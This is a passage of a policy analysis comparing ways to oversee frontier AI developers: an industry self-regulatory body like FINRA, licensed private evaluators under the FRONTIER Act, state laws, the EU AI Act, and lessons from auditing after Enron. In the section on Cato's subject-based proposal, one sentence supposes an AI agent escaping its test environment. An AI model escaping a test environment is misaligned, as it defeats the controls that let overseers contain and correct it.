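Supporters' first argument is that developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. Under both of Thomas's designs, developers would lend staff to the committees that draft technical rules. Safety officers from each company would also form a standing committee that could warn the board directly, and he suggests that the SRO might license these officers. A government agency can consult company staff too, but companies have more reason to send their best engineers to a body whose rules will bind them and their rivals.

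Any government agency would have trouble paying enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas estimates that one costs roughly $1 million a year, far above a civil service salary, and says a self-regulatory organization could pay that from industry money. He admits that Congress could in theory give an agency the same freedom, along with faster procedures and industry funding, but he overstates his case when he says it has never given a direct regulator these features. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, is funded by fees from the banks it supervises and sets its own pay scale. Its salaries are still far below $1 million, so Thomas is probably right that Congress would not tolerate paying that much.

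SROs can also change their rules quickly. Under Thomas's April design, a new benchmark or revised test could take effect at once, and the agency would have a period in which to suspend it. This would suit tests that become outdated within months as models improve. For major rules, an SRO would be faster than Congress but not necessarily faster than an agency with broad discretion, because the SRO must draft the rule and then persuade the agency to approve it.

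The newest argument for an SRO is that a president would have less control over its directors. Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal so that their decisions would not change with each administration. Thomas explains that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss those officials at will. An SRO's directors are private citizens, and Thomas would let only the board remove its own members and give them staggered terms of more than four years, so that no president could replace the board in a single term.

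This would do more to protect directors from being fired than their decisions from being overruled. The president would still control the supervising agency, which would approve the SRO's rules and budget and could veto candidates for the board. Other departments would also keep their own powers, so even if an SRO had approved Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department could still have used export controls to take it offline. Anthropic's draft bill addresses this by allowing only Commerce to suspend a frontier model, and requiring it to go to court to do so. A statute for an SRO would need a similar clause.

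### How much power a private body may hold

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private body help regulate others only if the body stays subordinate to public officials who have the final word. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a new coal law under which producers only proposed prices and a government commission set them.

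In 2020 Congress created a private SRO to write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2022 that this was unconstitutional under the doctrine, because the commission could not change the SRO's rules on policy grounds. Congress gave the commission that power the next month. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether the SRO's power to enforce the rules was lawful.

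FINRA has also been in court over its attempt to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. According to the Cato Institute, the federal appeals court in Washington found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion would have ended Alpine's securities business, so a later appeal might have come too late to save it.

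A decision to block a frontier model could be just as hard to undo, because a developer might lose its lead while it appealed. An SRO may therefore be unable to stop a release on its own authority when speed matters most. A workable alternative is for the SRO to run the test and report the result within hours, so that the supervisor can issue a temporary order. Thomas's July design moves in this direction by reserving suspensions after release for the supervisor. This arrangement would require the government to employ people who can understand an alarming result at short notice, so it would still have to pay to build expertise.

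Courts might also treat a nominally private AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) as part of the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down strong protections against dismissal for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors. The SEC appoints the board's members, and the parties agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The more control a supervisor has over choosing an AI SRO's directors, the more easily a president could argue that he may dismiss them. Thomas's proposal reduces this risk by having the board elect its own members, but that gives the public less say over who they are.

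### Whether the agency would take over

The Cato Institute doubts that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would keep its independence even if the courts approved it. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But about forty years later, in 1975, Congress gave the SEC much greater power over the exchanges and the brokers' association, after they had fallen short of what regulation required. The SEC has since reviewed more of their rules and disciplinary decisions, and has also influenced them informally.

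Cato concludes from this history that a loosely supervised private body exercises public power without answering to the public, and that the courts may object. But it also finds that closer supervision brings the approvals and delays the SRO was supposed to avoid.

FINRA's supporters can answer that the drift shows supervision working. Congress tightened control after the industry's regulators fell short, which is better than leaving them alone. FINRA still drafts its own rules and runs most inspections, and its large budget suggests that the SEC has not absorbed its work. But supporters who give this answer concede part of Cato's point, because it implies that anyone who wants an AI SRO for being light and fast should expect it to become heavier after its first big failure.

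Cato would instead have separate private bodies test for each danger. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would supervise those that deal with hacking, and the Department of Health and Human Services those that deal with biology. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing. A federal agency would either impose fines, suspensions and exclusion from the market itself, or promptly review them before they took effect.

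Matching the amount of government control to the severity of the decision makes legal sense. Dividing oversight by subject is less convincing for frontier AI. One model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer would answer to several bodies. An agent that escapes its test environment does not clearly fall under either agency. Cato also hopes that rival evaluators will compete to improve their methods, but acknowledges that companies may choose the body that applies the least pressure.

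### Money, secrets and measurement

Before the 2008 crisis, companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated those securities, and some very risky ones received top ratings. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. They accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but argue that its success will depend on details nobody has settled.

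An SRO has one advantage over the rating agencies, because a developer that received a bad result could not take its fees to a competitor. But the people who set the fees could still starve the SRO of money. Nguyen and her or his colleagues 

would therefore divide the work. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while companies would fund shared testing equipment. Thomas prefers a levy on companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, with upper and lower limits fixed by statute. The levy would spread the burden and protect the budget. It would not make the money neutral, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of the world's computing power and also develop or invest in frontier models.

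Nguyen and colleagues raise several difficulties that FINRA never had to face:

- **Spying.** A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services. Its findings could themselves be national secrets, but if intelligence agencies controlled it too closely, the public and America's allies might not trust it.
- **Access.** Developers now decide, release by release, what evaluators may see. An SRO that depended on their permission could judge only what they chose to show it.
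- **Measurement.** An examiner can check a broker's accounts against the trades. Nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model is dangerous.
- **Scope.** People who worry about jobs or privacy may not trust a body that tests only for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear.

A statute could guarantee access and require secure facilities. A government regulator would face the measurement problem just as much, so it is a reason to be modest about any approval rather than an argument against SROs in particular. The worry about scope applies more directly to SROs, because companies have helped define the SRO's task. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* observes that Google "is helping define what counts as an AI problem" when it separates national security risks from everything else. A narrow remit makes an SRO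 easier to run and to defend in court. But Congress should choose the boundary, and the SRO should not become an excuse for neglecting harms outside it.

### When the members are a handful of rivals

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen. The difference matters because FINRA's large membership is part of what makes it independent of any one firm. Its budget averages about $430,000 per member, so no ordinary firm can do it much harm by withholding support. If twelve developers split an AI SRO's budget equally, each would supply more than 8% of it. Each would also have lobbyists and a well-known chief executive who could take a complaint directly to the White House.

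A small membership also has advantages. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud while his firm was one of thousands under FINRA and its predecessor. A frontier developer would be hard to overlook in a body with only twelve members. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations shows that a small industry body can be strict, but its members competed far less than AI developers do.

Thomas hopes that competition will help. He argues that every company wants its rivals to face scrutiny, and that since each rule costs some firms more than others, somebody will always want it enforced. That may be true when one company is far more careless than the rest. But companies with similar weaknesses could tolerate each other's breaches, which is easier to arrange among a dozen firms than among thousands. This has happened even in a large industry. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never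 quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, a habit that kept their profit on each trade high. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, but outsiders discovered the habit from published prices. The SEC responded by requiring more public members in that body's governance. An AI SRO would need to publish enough of its results for outsiders to do similar work.

Some of the rivals are also linked by ownership. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. Thomas mentions voting blocs based on such ties as one reason for an independent majority. Suppose twelve member firms elect five industry directors, who sit with eight independent ones. If each firm casts one vote for each seat, any seven firms that vote together can fill all five seats. Cumulative voting would prevent this by letting a firm put all five of its votes on one candidate. Any three firms voting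 together could then secure a seat, however the other nine voted.

On that board the five industry directors need two independents to form a majority of seven, so the choice of independents matters more than the exact number of seats. Thomas would require each new candidate to win a majority among the industry directors as well as among the independents, so that both sides respect whoever is chosen. Three industry directors could then block a candidate they expected to be tough, which looks like a mistake. Industry should be able to comment on candidates, but a veto gives a few companies too much control over who judges them. At NERC, by contrast, trustees must be independent of the electricity companies, which help draft standards and vote on them before they reach the board.

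Independent directors still have to rely on staff, who may hope to work for the firms they inspect. An examiner who leaves FINRA can choose among thousands of brokerages, but someone who tests frontier models for $1 million a year has only a few possible employers at that salary, and most of them would be firms the examiner had just inspected. A waiting period of a year or two before joining a member would reduce the temptation to be lenient, although it might also deter some of the best candidates. The supervisor should repeat a sample of the SRO's tests with its own staff so that it doesn't rely entirely on the SRO's examiners to judge the members.

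Penalties would also be harder to use. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without most investors noticing, but an AI SRO that suspended one of its largest members would cut off millions of users and send their business to competitors that sit on its board. The suspended company would suspect those competitors' motives. An AI SRO would need lesser penalties that it was willing to use often, such as extra testing or fines. It would also need a supervisor with no commercial interest in the result to decide on the rare suspension.

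## Statutory duties checked by private evaluators

Most recent American legislation on frontier AI requires each developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. An independent evaluator (an outside organisation that tests models or audits safety practices) checks the developer's work. A self-regulatory organisation, by contrast, lets developers help write rules for their whole industry.

Different parties do the four jobs of rule-making. The legislature drafts the general duties and each developer drafts the details. The statute gives the developer's plan legal force by making it illegal for a company to ignore its own plan. The evaluator applies the plan to particular models and practices, and a public official, usually an attorney general, asks a court to punish breaches. The main attraction is that officials don't have to invent a good test for every new model.

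The weakness of this approach is that a company can avoid breaches by promising little. How serious this is depends largely on whether the evaluator has to check that the developer followed its plan (a compliance audit) or judge whether the plan is good enough (an adequacy assessment). A compliance audit would catch a developer that promised to test its models for knowledge of biological weapons and then didn't, but not one whose plan never mentioned the test.

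### What the states require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California, New York and Illinois as states whose laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires neither kind of check. Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February.

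New York's RAISE Act follows much of this but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent compliance audits, which Tam reports in *United States* will begin in 2028. Tam also reports that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

California's two newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the evaluators themselves. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. The state needs a register before it can strike off bad auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers' safety measures. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits.

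### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed federal version is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
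- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. They must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. They must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

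Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. An engineer can estimate parts of that comparison, but deciding how much benefit to customers justifies a given risk of killing other people is a value judgement. The bill gives that judgement first to a private organisation hired by the developer. In Britain, Parliament and a regulator with a lay majority make the comparable judgements about embryos.

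An assessment would go through these steps:

1. The IVO examines the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports at least every six months. It sends the report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to have the findings softened.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will carry out any corrections the IVO recommended.
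3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to report that too. This helps with models that change between assessments.

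The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation, such as withholding records, missing a deadline or misrepresenting what it has done. But it does not list inadequate mitigation as a violation. A developer could apparently respond to the IVO's recommendations by describing very little action, publish the unfavourable opinion and carry on. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, has asked for more power to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

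The government's main power does begin at that late stage. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a full one. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the Fable 5 order in June.

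The Under Secretary could raise the bill's coverage thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act if smaller companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing. The adequacy assessments would also start late. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed to hire one. If officials used all 180 days and licensed an IVO immediately afterwards, a developer could wait about 18 months after enactment before hiring one.

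The July text would also override state law on the same subjects. It grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages that was heavily criticized for overriding state law, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the ones targeted, so Illinois's audits might never begin. On 19 November she proposed keeping stricter state laws and displacing only weaker ones, but Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that no bill text had followed. Her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico's account, as reported by Lau and colleagues. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

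### The rival drafts

The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, and its sponsors are still seeking expert advice on the text, according to one of them, Don Beyer. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the Act would include civil penalties, emergency authority and minimum federal requirements that states could exceed. Another sponsor, Celeste Maloy, promises "an outside set of eyes" on companies' work. Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a separate proposal based on government standards.

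Anthropic has shared a private draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that, under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. To halt a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk on roughly the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. A judge could still act on harm that a model might foreseeably cause, but that would be much harder to prove than damage already done.

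Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than his company's draft. According to Common Dreams, it would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem months before it appeared in a written report, but would also work every day beside the people whose work needed criticism.

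| Law or draft | Who is covered | Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developers | No outside check required | Developer, if it wants one | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers | Independent compliance auditor | Presumably the developer | Not through the audit |
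| California SB 813 (signed; details from the 2025 bill) | Developers that seek certification | Private bodies approved by the state | Developer | No |
| California AB 1405 (signed; details from the 2025 bill) | AI auditors | A state agency enrols the auditors | Auditor's client | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Three tiers, by computing, revenue and spending | Auditor for large developers; licensed IVO as well for very large ones | Developer | Commerce Secretary, temporarily, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
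| Trahan's revisions (summary only) | Frontier developers | As in July, with added audits of AI-led development | No change reported | No change reported |
| SAFE AI Act (outline only) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators and an outside check | Not stated in the sponsors' announcement | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's bill (private draft) | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Not stated in Baker Botts' summary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

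### The European version

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

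A code of practice turns these duties into detailed commitments. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must show compliance in some other way. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

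Under the safety chapter, each developer writes its own framework and normally brings in outside evaluators. It may skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The developer chooses the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, but the EU does not.

The European Commission partly makes up for this with its own powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, about the same as the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine for a single violation charged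 for four years. Four months is too short to expect the Commission to have finished a contested case, and developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

The Commission's power to appoint its own experts is valuable even if it is rarely used. A developer has less to gain from hiring a friendly evaluator if a public authority can send its own.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

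The theory behind licensed evaluators goes back to a 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They developed it further in 2023. Under their proposal, a government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

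Competition should then encourage private regulators to find cheaper and less intrusive ways to get the same result. One might monitor a developer's systems automatically, while another sends inspectors. The government would not have to know in advance which method works better. It could also employ fewer specialists, because it would supervise a few regulators instead of every model, but it would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad regulator.

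Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could choose to meet a higher standard of care set by one of them. In return, it would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, though not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball proposes that these bodies examine the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because developers update their models almost weekly. A private body could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

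The liability protection is the main reason a developer would join, but it is also the most doubtful part of the plan. Courts have hardly begun to decide when a developer is liable for a customer's crime, so a company might accept strict supervision in exchange for certainty. But victims would lose a possible source of compensation, and the developer would lose a reason to take precautions beyond those its certifier required. If every licensed certifier could grant the same protection, developers would be tempted to choose the least demanding one. A legislature could reduce that temptation by cancelling the protection of all a certifier's clients if the certifier lost its licence.

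The FRONTIER Act protects the evaluators instead. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But a careless IVO would pay victims nothing, though it would risk its licence and reputation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's plan for regulation. It treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for the other duties.

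### Would developers choose lenient checkers?

A developer could pick the less demanding of two licensed evaluators, just as companies chose their own credit-rating agencies before 2008. A strict evaluator may then lower its standards to keep its clients. It could do this without taking a bribe, by resolving a few uncertain questions in the client's favour.

The small number of potential clients makes this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and the FRONTIER Act would require adequacy assessments only from very large developers. An evaluator with two of them as clients could lose half its income by displeasing one.

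Supporters reply that an evaluator also depends on its licence. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will be accountable for real-world outcomes. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the fault and recommended a correction that the developer ignored. This exception would give an IVO a good reason to report faults in writing. It could also lead an overcautious IVO to list every conceivable fault, making the serious ones harder to notice.

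The threat works well only if somebody can tell good evaluators from bad ones. Accident records are a poor way to do this when accidents are rare and terrible. Suppose, for illustration, that a lenient evaluator leaves its client with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a strict one reduces the chance to 0.1%. After ten years, the lenient evaluator has about a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰) and the strict one about 99% (0.999¹⁰). Rather than wait for accidents, the government would have to repeat some of the evaluators' work and look for faults they had missed.

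The FRONTIER Act would also bar a compliance auditor and its client from owning a financial interest in each other, and bar the client from making payment depend on the result. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. But the bill itself does not require a developer to change its IVO after a set number of years or to justify dismissing one. An honest evaluator could therefore lose its largest client after an unwelcome report, unless the regulations added such protection.

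### Accounting before and after Enron

The United States has regulated company accounts in a similar way since the 1930s. Federal law requires public companies to publish accurate accounts, which each company prepares itself and pays a private auditor to check. From the late 1970s, each auditing firm in the profession's review scheme also had another firm examine its methods every three years, and a board funded by the profession oversaw these reviews.

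Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest auditing firms, passed a peer review by its competitor Deloitte around the start of 2002. Andersen's client Enron had collapsed a month earlier, after hiding enormous debts. The SEC had also penalised Andersen in 2001 for approving false accounts at another company, Waste Management. In 25 years of peer review, none of the largest firms was known to have failed.

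Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose Enron, but the partners who dealt with Enron had much more at stake. If an AI evaluator had two clients, the whole organisation would face pressure similar to what those partners faced.

In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set auditing standards and to inspect and punish auditors, under the SEC's supervision. The Board inspects the largest firms every year. It is funded mainly by a levy on public companies, so auditors cannot withhold its funding. The same law banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors,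 but independent directors must now make the appointment.

Research suggests that the old peer review system was better than its reputation. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in 2005 that audit firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after bad ones. Another study found that smaller firms with bad reviews had more malpractice claims, which suggests that reviewers could recognise poor work. Clients seem to have learned less from the new board. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that its inspection reports had little effect on which auditors companies hired. The board does not publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

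Inspection, however, seems to change how auditors behave. Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with those in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often warned that a client might fail. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. All the companies were subject to the same American law, which makes it easier to attribute the difference to inspection rather than to the other reforms of 2002. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett also found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the companies' auditors came under the board's oversight, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

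Public inspection has not made all private audits reliable. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest American firms the rate was 20%. These figures overstate how common the problem is because inspectors concentrate on risky audits, but financial auditing has far more settled rules than AI safety.

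The board's position has weakened. In 2025 House Republicans tried to move its duties into the SEC through a budget bill, and the attempt failed only because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the change did not belong in that bill. That July, the SEC's chairman asked the board's head to leave. Early in 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members to the board and approved a smaller budget for it. Evaluators of frontier AI would need a similar inspector, and a future administration could weaken it without changing the developers' duties.

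### Letting someone else pick the checker

After the Enron reforms, companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested an alternative in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

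Auditors under the old system reported many factories as just within the legal limit when their pollution was above it. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results do not separate the effect of assigning the auditors from the effect of checking their work. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring a model's dangerous abilities. The experiment is still the most direct test of the worry that checkers will be lenient, and it confirmed that worry.

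The FRONTIER Act could adopt a similar arrangement, with the Under Secretary assigning IVOs and paying them from a levy on the largest developers. This would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, since an IVO could no longer win a client by offering a cheaper or less disruptive assessment. IVOs could still compete for licences and for a good record when officials repeated their tests. Price competition would probably be weak anyway, because the market has about five clients.

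There may not be enough good evaluators to assign. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market for these checks does not yet exist, so the government should do the first ones itself and gradually hand them over to evaluators it has approved. Representative Josh Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. But a developer could generally release its model if the agency missed its deadline, so a shortage of government staff would weaken that check too.

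The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government team could be faster and more independent while there are so few laboratories. This argument is persuasive for tests involving classified information about weapons, because private evaluators can hardly run them without the government's help. Private evaluators could start with compliance audits, where the developer's own plan gives them a definite standard to check against.

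The FRONTIER Act already contains a safeguard that would be useful if Congress prefers to let developers choose their evaluators. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The July text does not require a different IVO to do this assessment, but a short amendment could add that requirement. A lenient evaluator would then know that a competitor chosen by the government might soon examine the same model.

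## Which conditions favour which rule-maker

The FRONTIER Act relies on private evaluators but puts a public official above them. That arrangement makes sense if private bodies are quicker and better informed than government, and if government is harder for industry to influence. People make these three claims about many industries, usually without saying when they hold.

### Do private bodies revise rules faster?

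Comparing a private guideline with a statute makes government look slower than it is. Parliament last overhauled the British fertility act in 2008, but the regulator, the HFEA, has published nine editions of its code since 1991, or about one every four years. ASRM's recent updates to its embryo limits, in 2013, 2017 and 2021, also came four years apart.

Schuett and colleagues point out that private bodies can also be slow, especially when many parties have to agree. The International Organization for Standardization typically takes about three years to produce a standard. The European Commission asked two private standards bodies to write technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing some of the Act's duties.

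Government can act very quickly when it skips the usual steps. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline three days after its public release, without an interagency review or a published test. How fast a body moves seems to depend mostly on how many people must agree and whether they must give reasons for their decision. Nobody seems to have systematically compared how long public and private bodies take to revise similar rules.

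A quick revision can also make a rule weaker. During the financial crisis, American banks had to report some assets at very low market prices. The rule came from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards the SEC recognises. On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told the board's chairman that Congress would change the rule if he didn't. Three weeks later the board voted to give banks more latitude. The old rule may have exaggerated some losses, but the board moved fast because banks and politicians were pressing it. A single company can move even faster, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment in February.

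Speed helps most with the parts of a rule that go out of date quickly. A test of hacking ability may be obsolete within months, while a decision about how much risk the public should accept can last for years. A statute could let a technical body replace or tighten a test immediately but require public comment and official approval before the body loosens one. Developers would object that an overly strict test also does harm, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

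### Does knowing more lead a body to serve the public?

Developers know more about their own models than officials do. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators, by contrast, at first had more relevant expertise than industry because the US military had developed the technology. But the gap in AI may be smaller than critics of government suggest. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, accepts that the American and British AI safety institutes have by most accounts hired able staff.

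Expertise does not guarantee good conduct. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a joint research committee and promised to investigate the dangers of smoking. By the early 1960s, scientists at several of the companies accepted that smoking caused cancer, yet the industry kept telling the public for decades that the question was open. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had defrauded the public. They had the knowledge and a joint body through which to share it, but telling the truth would have reduced their sales.

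Schuett and colleagues consider a rule-maker's expertise and its incentives separately. They also ask whether a higher authority can supervise the rule-maker and take the task back. A standards body full of company engineers might have enough expertise but the wrong incentives, and there might be no higher authority able to supervise it or take the task back.

A regulator doesn't need to know everything the developer knows. In the economic models of drug approval that Carpenter and Ezell describe, the company starts with better information about its product, but the regulator sees every experiment. The company also tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator probably demands stronger evidence before launch than the company would.

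Drug companies would find it hard to hide a trial, because they must register any drug they study in people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part. A frontier developer, by contrast, can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. An AI regulator would therefore probably benefit more from a right to see all the test records than from trying to hire as many experts as the developers have.

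Ball thinks companies would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body, because a regulator might use it against them. INPO's private reports have the same advantage, but any such body must be required to report serious findings to someone who can act on them.

### Are statutory regulators less prone to capture?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. A few companies that each stand to gain a lot will lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. Stigler tested this on the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks threatened the railways less.

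The theory explains some regulation well, but it is less able to explain laws that impose large costs on a powerful industry. In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to the car safety and pollution laws of the previous two decades, which campaigners and ambitious politicians had won by mobilising a scattered public. Around the same time, Congress removed rules that had protected airlines and trucking companies from competition, against the wishes of many of those companies.

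Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued in 2013 that people allege regulatory capture too easily. A critic has to show that the industry's own actions moved a rule away from the public interest. Evidence that the industry benefits from the rule is not enough, since the public may benefit too. Even a partly captured regulator may be better than having no regulator.

Later studies suggest that public regulators vary a good deal:

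- Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspected in turn, on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers linked state leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that examiners were hoping for jobs in banking.
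- Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.
- A study of SEC trial lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues mostly pointed the other way. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had tended to pursue cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills.

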